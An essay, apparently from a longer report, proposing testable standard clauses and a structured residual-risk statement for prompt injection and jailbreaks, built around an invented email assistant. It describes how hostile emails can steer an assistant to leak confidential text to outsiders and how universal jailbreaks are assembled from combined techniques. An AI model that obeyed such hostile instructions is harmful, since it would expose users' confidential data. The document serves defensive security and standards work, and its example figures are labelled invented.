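| Wording | Example for the email assistant | What would breach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General warning | "The supplier shall inform customers that hostile emails may influence the assistant." | Giving no warning |
| Maximum failure rate | "No more than 1% of hostile emails shall cause a leak." | A test with a higher rate |
| Limit after a bypass | "The assistant shall not send a file to an outside address, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes." | One file that gets out |
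| Structured disclosure | "The supplier shall give customers a statement with the following fields, from tests of the version it delivers." | A missing or false entry |

ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, relies on a general warning. Such a warning takes almost no effort to write, stays true after every update and doesn't help attackers. It also discourages suppliers from promising complete protection, which Vassilev thinks nobody can honestly do. But a careful supplier and a careless one would issue the same warning, so the head of IT couldn't use it to choose between them.

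A laboratory can check a maximum failure rate, as it can check the limits for fingerprint readers. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026), a voluntary specification, gives the example of an invented company that sells an assistant for summarising support tickets and drafting replies. The company requires that no readable personal data appear in answers or logs, but its metric allows such data in up to 0.5% of them. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because the scanning software can raise false alarms. In the sample report, the measured rate is 0.3%, so the assistant passes.

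An assistant that writes 10,000 answers a month could therefore leak personal data in 50 of them and still conform to a rule against leaking any. The sample report also omits the number of answers scanned. Three leaks in 1,000 answers and 12 in 4,000 are both a rate of 0.3%, but the 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.8% for the first, which is over the threshold, and just under 0.5% for the second. The count also excludes any leaks the scanner doesn't detect.

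In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) defends failure rates as evidence about common harms. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts without a failure are strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. A standard could therefore reasonably specify a maximum rate for frequent failures. For attacks, it would also have to describe the attacker, as the results for Gemini 4 Argon showed.

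David C's worst-case test and the methods Gutfraind and Bier recommend both support limiting the damage after a bypass. So does Vassilev's advice, in NIST's announcement of his theorem, to prepare for "when, not if" an exploit occurs. A reviewer can check a damage limit in the code without estimating how often attacks succeed. But like the permission check, such a limit does little for a general chatbot, where the harm is the text itself.

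Several researchers favour a structured disclosure. Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting tests that found no failure. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agents, suggests a report that covers the system, the attacker, the pass thresholds, the test results and the conditions for withdrawing an update. However, a supplier could disclose terrible results and still comply. A buyer, or a standard for one type of product, would have to add a maximum failure rate where the possible damage calls for it. That limit should differ between products, since an assistant with access to payroll could do more damage than a chatbot that reads out the canteen menu.

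### The fields and the reasons for them

The statement should start with one harmful event that an observer could confirm, such as confidential text reaching an outsider. "Prompt injection" is too vague because it names an attack technique, not a harmful event. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) classifies harms and attack techniques separately. It also mentions WASP, a benchmark for web agents that distinguishes attacks that merely divert the agent from those that achieve the attacker's aim. A supplier that could choose between these two counts after the test would probably report the lower one.

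The statement should also specify the attacker's access, skill and attempt budget. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, show how much skill matters. They built jailbreaks by combining known techniques and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons. Against the least robust model, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 385 of 500 built by an experienced tester. A supplier that reported only the random search would understate an expert's success rate by a factor of about 12.

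The supplier should also state the threshold *t* and the exact versions of the model, system prompt, classifier and tools. An update can improve a product in one respect and weaken it in another. When Timm and colleagues compared two versions of one model, the newer version had no universal jailbreaks for biology, but it had about as many as before, or more, in the other four areas. A supplier that rents its model should use a fixed version if the developer offers one, because the model may otherwise change without notice.

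The entry on the test method should include the testers' instructions, or at least a summary. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), the area of risk named in the instructions affects the results about as much as the choice of model. The supplier should also name the tester, say who paid for the test, and explain who or what decided whether an attack had succeeded. The automatic judge that Timm and colleagues used missed 33% of the biology jailbreaks and 11% of the hacking jailbreaks that people had identified. For the email assistant, a server log can show whether the text left the company.

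Suppliers may tune their products to the test. Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret because developers can train a model on published prompts and raise its score without making it more robust. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold test collections under controlled access and that laboratories register their pass criteria before testing. Writing new attacks for each product makes tuning harder still, but a supplier could hire several laboratories and publish only the best result. Suppliers should therefore have to list every test of the version they deliver.

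A residual-risk statement should give results as raw counts, with an upper limit and the success rate for several numbers of attempts. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. Even exact counts can mislead if the unit is unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses for four of 328 prompts, but the model answered each prompt five times, so, as Kaur points out, readers can't work out the share of harmful answers, which is what matters to users. Similarly, if an expert sends 100 emails and learns from each reply, the emails should be counted together as one trial.

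Exact counts can also make results look more certain than the test supports. Maple and colleagues withheld individual systems' results for each type of harm because they had only 24 basic prompts per type and an automatic judge that made too many errors. Any margin of error would have accounted only for sampling error. Withholding them was sensible for a public comparison of named products, but a customer deciding whether to switch on a feature is better off with a rough figure and a note on its weaknesses. The supplier should therefore write "3 of 40 scenarios" instead of "7.5%" and list the errors that the upper limit doesn't cover.

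The statement should report the false-alarm rate beside the attack results, measured at the same threshold. In tests by Maple and colleagues, three systems gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain words. The systems may have refused anything written in the style of a jailbreak. An email classifier that did the same would block an odd but harmless note from a stressed colleague, so the harmless emails used to measure the false-alarm rate should include some odd ones.

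The supplier should describe the worst consequence that could follow if every probabilistic safeguard failed and an attacker controlled what the model writes. It should also name the code that prevents anything worse and state how many customers use the same version, because an attack email that works against one customer may work against all of them.

The supplier should then list what nobody tested. Maple and colleagues, for example, state that they didn't test images, multi-turn conversations or agents with tools. *On the Framing Effect* warns that a test can't certify that a system is free of harms the test's instructions left out.

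Such a list could help attackers, as could details of successful attacks. Maple and colleagues publish their scoring rules, the judge's error rates and pooled results, but keep the attack prompts and code for authorised auditors. Timm and colleagues published a redacted report and offer the full one to governments, developers and established researchers. A supplier could put broad categories in the statement and the working attacks in a confidential annex. The head of IT can block attachments only if she knows they were not tested. Disclosing this also shows an attacker where to look, but he could find that out by sending one email.

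The last fields record who receives the statement, who accepts the risk, when the statement expires and which events require an earlier retest.

### What ETSI's documents already cover

ETSI's two documents cover parts of most fields. The last column contains proposals that go beyond both documents.

| Field | EN 304 223 or TS 104 008 | Proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful event | Shall document the risks (TS) | One observable event per statement |
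| Attacker | – | Access, skill and attempt budget |
| Versions | Shall keep track of versions (EN); shall put a version and date on results (TS) | Give the versions and threshold to customers |
| Test method and tester | Shall document the method (TS); should use independent testers (EN) | Testers' instructions, who paid, all tests of the version |
| Results | Should quantify or otherwise document variability (TS) | Raw counts, upper limit, success by number of attempts |
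| False alarms | – | Rate at the delivered threshold |
| Worst consequence | Should describe potential impacts (EN) | Assume a bypass; name the code that limits the damage; number of customers |
| Not tested | Shall highlight limitations and possible failure modes (EN) | List of untested attacks and channels |
| Recipients and acceptance | Shall tell operators and end-users about unresolved threats (EN) | Name of the person who accepts the risk, and any conditions |
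| Expiry and retests | Shall set how often to measure (TS); should retest after major updates (EN) | Expiry date, after which the acceptance lapses |

Small developers may find all this expensive, because hiring people to attack the product costs far more than filling in a form. Kaur argues that laboratories already have the data for the template. That is plausible for counts and versions, but the template also requires developers to report how often the test method succeeds against a model known to be dangerous, and a company with ten employees is unlikely to have such a model.

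A standard could limit cost by basing the amount of testing on the worst consequence. If code rules out the harmful event, the supplier would describe the code and how it checked that code, and could leave out the attack results. A small company could then save money by removing a permission, which is often safer anyway. Automated attacks may also make testing cheaper. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for the least robust model costs about $58 on average, assuming access to their tools.

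### A statement for the email assistant

This statement covers the redesigned assistant with one addition: employees can send its messages to outside addresses that they type in themselves.

| Field | Entry (all names, dates and figures are invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful event | Because of a hostile email, confidential text from an employee's mailbox reaches an outsider in a message that the employee asked the assistant to write |
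| Attacker | An outsider who can email employees and owns a trial copy; proficient but not an expert; uses public information; makes up to 100 attempts per scenario |
| Versions | Assistant 4.2; model M-3, fixed version of 1 August 2026; system prompt 17; classifier 5.1 with *t* = 0.62; tools for searching, drafting and sending |
| Test method and tester | Test A: 600 unrelated hostile emails from public collections, one attempt each. Test B: attacks written against this version in 40 scenarios, with a fresh start in each. Example Labs ran both in September 2026, and the supplier paid. The server log showed whether text had left. There were no other tests of this version |
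| Results of test A | Leaks from 0 of 600 emails; 95% upper limit 0.5% |
| Results of test B | Leaks in 0 of 40 scenarios on the first attempt, 1 within 10 attempts and 3 within 100; 95% upper limits 7%, 11% and 18% |
| False alarms | The classifier withheld 40 of 2,000 harmless emails (2%) at the same threshold |
| Worst consequence after a bypass | The attacker receives any text from the ten emails that the assistant retrieved for the message. Code blocks access to other mailboxes and refuses addresses that the employee hasn't typed. 1,000 customers use this version |
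| Not tested | Attachments and images; languages other than English; attacks spread over several emails; attackers who can see the classifier's scores |
| Recipients and acceptance | The supplier informs the head of IT, who informs employees. She accepted the risk on 5 October 2026 for all departments except payroll and legal, on condition that the assistant ignores attachments |
| Expiry and retests | Expires on 31 March 2027. The supplier retests earlier if the model, prompt, classifier, threshold or tools change, or if somebody reports a working bypass |

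The head of IT can act on this. If the company receives 200 widely copied hostile emails a year, the upper limit in test A allows for about one leak a year. Test B is more worrying, because a patient attacker might succeed in up to 18% of its scenarios. She can't lower that figure herself, but she can keep the feature away from the departments with the most sensitive mail. She has also switched off attachments until the supplier tests them, because they are on the list of untested channels.

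The 18% figure applies to attackers like the testers. An expert with three months might do much better, and the supplier has no figure for that case. Only the entry on the worst consequence still holds for such an attacker, provided the code works as described.

### Who can accept the risk

The assistant's supplier probably rents the model from a larger developer and sells the assistant to the company. The company's employees and clients bear some of the consequences when it fails. Each party knows something that the next one needs. The developer knows how well the model resisted attacks, the supplier knows which tools it connected to the assistant, and the company knows what its mailboxes contain.

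TS 104 008 lets a supplier's assessment software query a component provider's results, and ETSI calls the resulting sequence a "chain of assurance". If the model loses its conformity status, the supplier finds out at the next query. But a product can fail even if every component conforms, because the danger often comes from combining them. A model that sometimes obeys hostile emails is far more dangerous once somebody connects it to a function that sends files. The supplier therefore needs to run its own tests of the whole assistant, not just forward the developer's results.

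The supplier also can't accept the risk for its customers. In ETSI's example of the support assistant, the supplier's engineers documented a leak rate below 0.5% as acceptable, although the personal data belonged to other people. A better rule would let the supplier propose a limit and have the customer's risk owner accept or reject it. For the email assistant, the risk owner is the head of IT. ETSI already requires operators like her company to choose controls that fit their risk tolerance, taking costs into account.

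TS 104 008 should be corrected where it excludes a risk from the assessment once somebody accepts it. Under that provision, if the head of IT accepted a risk, it would no longer be monitored, whereas ISO/IEC keep accepted risks under review. A standard should require accepted risks to stay in the statement and in later tests.

Employees need a much shorter version, such as "Before you send a message to an outsider, check the draft for information you didn't ask for, because a hidden instruction in an email can make the assistant add it." This gives them a specific action to take, unlike a general warning about AI.

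### Three weak clauses, rewritten

A "shall" clause works only if an assessor can tell whether the supplier has met it. Suppliers can control what they test, what they report and which addresses their code refuses, but not what new attacks people will devise. The rewritten clauses use "shall" and "should" as ETSI does, and avoid "must", which ETSI allows only in direct citations.

| Weak clause | Testable clause |
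| --- | --- |
| "The product prevents data leaks through prompt injection." | "The product shall refuse to send a message to any outside address that the user has not typed in the current request, whatever the model outputs. The supplier shall list every other route by which data can leave the product, and should remove those that the product does not need." |
| "The developer shall ensure that the system withstands adversarial attacks." | "The developer shall name the harmful events that the system is to withstand and the access, skill and attempt budget of the assumed attacker. In a test with such an attacker, the 95% upper limit on the share of scenarios in which a named event occurs shall not exceed P. An independent laboratory should carry out the test." |
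| "The provider shall use state-of-the-art safeguards." | "Before each release, the provider shall test the product against at least 1,000 combinations, drawn at random, of the techniques in the current edition of list L. No combination shall succeed on 75% or more of the harmful requests in any area. The provider should also test attacks that adapt to the product." |

The revised "prevents" clause covers only what code can enforce. It doesn't cover confidential text in a message to an address the user typed, so the email assistant also needs the second clause.

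The customer or an industry body sets the value of P in the second clause. A low value takes many scenarios to verify. If P is 5%, the laboratory must test at least 59 scenarios, and with only 59, every attack must fail. The statement above has an upper limit of 18%, so it would fail by a wide margin. Failing it may be right for payroll but too strict for a department that handles only press releases.

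The third clause follows the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues wrote for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. A product that fails the standard is below the state of the art, because it lacks defences that other developers have already described and deployed. A product may still be insecure if it passes. The standard's 67 techniques combine into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. Tests on a sample of these found no universal jailbreak in two developers' current models, so a good product can meet the standard.

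It may be too low in places. A jailbreak that works on 70% of requests doesn't count as universal, and the list leaves out attacks that learn from the product's responses, such as the one the UK's AI Security Institute used against Constitutional Classifiers. It also covers only help with hacking and with weapons that could cause mass casualties. A standard for email assistants would need its own list of prompt-injection techniques, and someone would have to keep it up to date.

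### Keeping the statement up to date

A statement can become wrong because the product changes or because attackers improve. EN 304 223 only recommends new tests after a major update, but it requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. That requirement would cover a supplier that switches to a new model, but it might not cover a new system prompt or a higher threshold, either of which could let more attacks through.

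TS 104 008 describes how an organisation can repeat its checks automatically:

1. The organisation compiles the laws, standards and internal rules that apply to its system.
2. It turns them into requirements, each with a metric, a threshold and a measurement, and records them in a file that software can read. It has to justify each threshold by the system's intended use.
3. Software takes the measurements on a schedule, whenever a new model goes into service, and after warning signs such as a drop in performance.
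4. The software compares the results with the thresholds. If a result misses its threshold, the system's conformity status is revoked or adjusted.
5. Staff correct the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

The organisation can review the results itself or give them to an outside assessor. A certification body could also issue a "living certificate", which it would renew or revoke using a continuous stream of data. In ETSI's second example, a sales forecasting model becomes temporarily non-conformant because current data no longer resemble its training data, and the supplier gets about a week to correct it.

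For the email assistant, the supplier could rerun the 600 copied emails every week and after every change. This would catch a careless update, such as one that lets calendar invitations skip the classifier. But the test is still static, so a classifier trained on those 600 emails could keep passing for years while attackers moved on to other wordings.

Vassilev recommends a monitor-and-update model, which adds the missing search for new attacks. Testers constantly look for prompts that defeat the guardrails, developers update the guardrails against each one the testers find, and the organisation prepares to recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

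Vassilev's goal is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford, which he concedes may be expensive. A supplier that adopts this goal should count the attacker's possible gains across all its customers. Suppose finding a bypass costs $20,000 and a leak from one customer is worth $100 to the attacker. Attacking one customer would lose money, but sending the same email to 1,000 customers could bring in $100,000. The attacker earns less if the supplier can switch off outside messages for all customers within an hour of the first report.

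The supplier could combine the two approaches by running the automatic test weekly and after every change, and hiring testers to attack the product every six months. It should bring the attack test forward after a change to the model or its tools, or when somebody publishes a bypass. The six-month interval is a judgement, and a shorter one would be better if attacks are improving quickly. If the supplier has no new results by 31 March 2027, the head of IT's acceptance lapses, and she has to either switch off outside messages or accept the risk again knowing that the figures are old.
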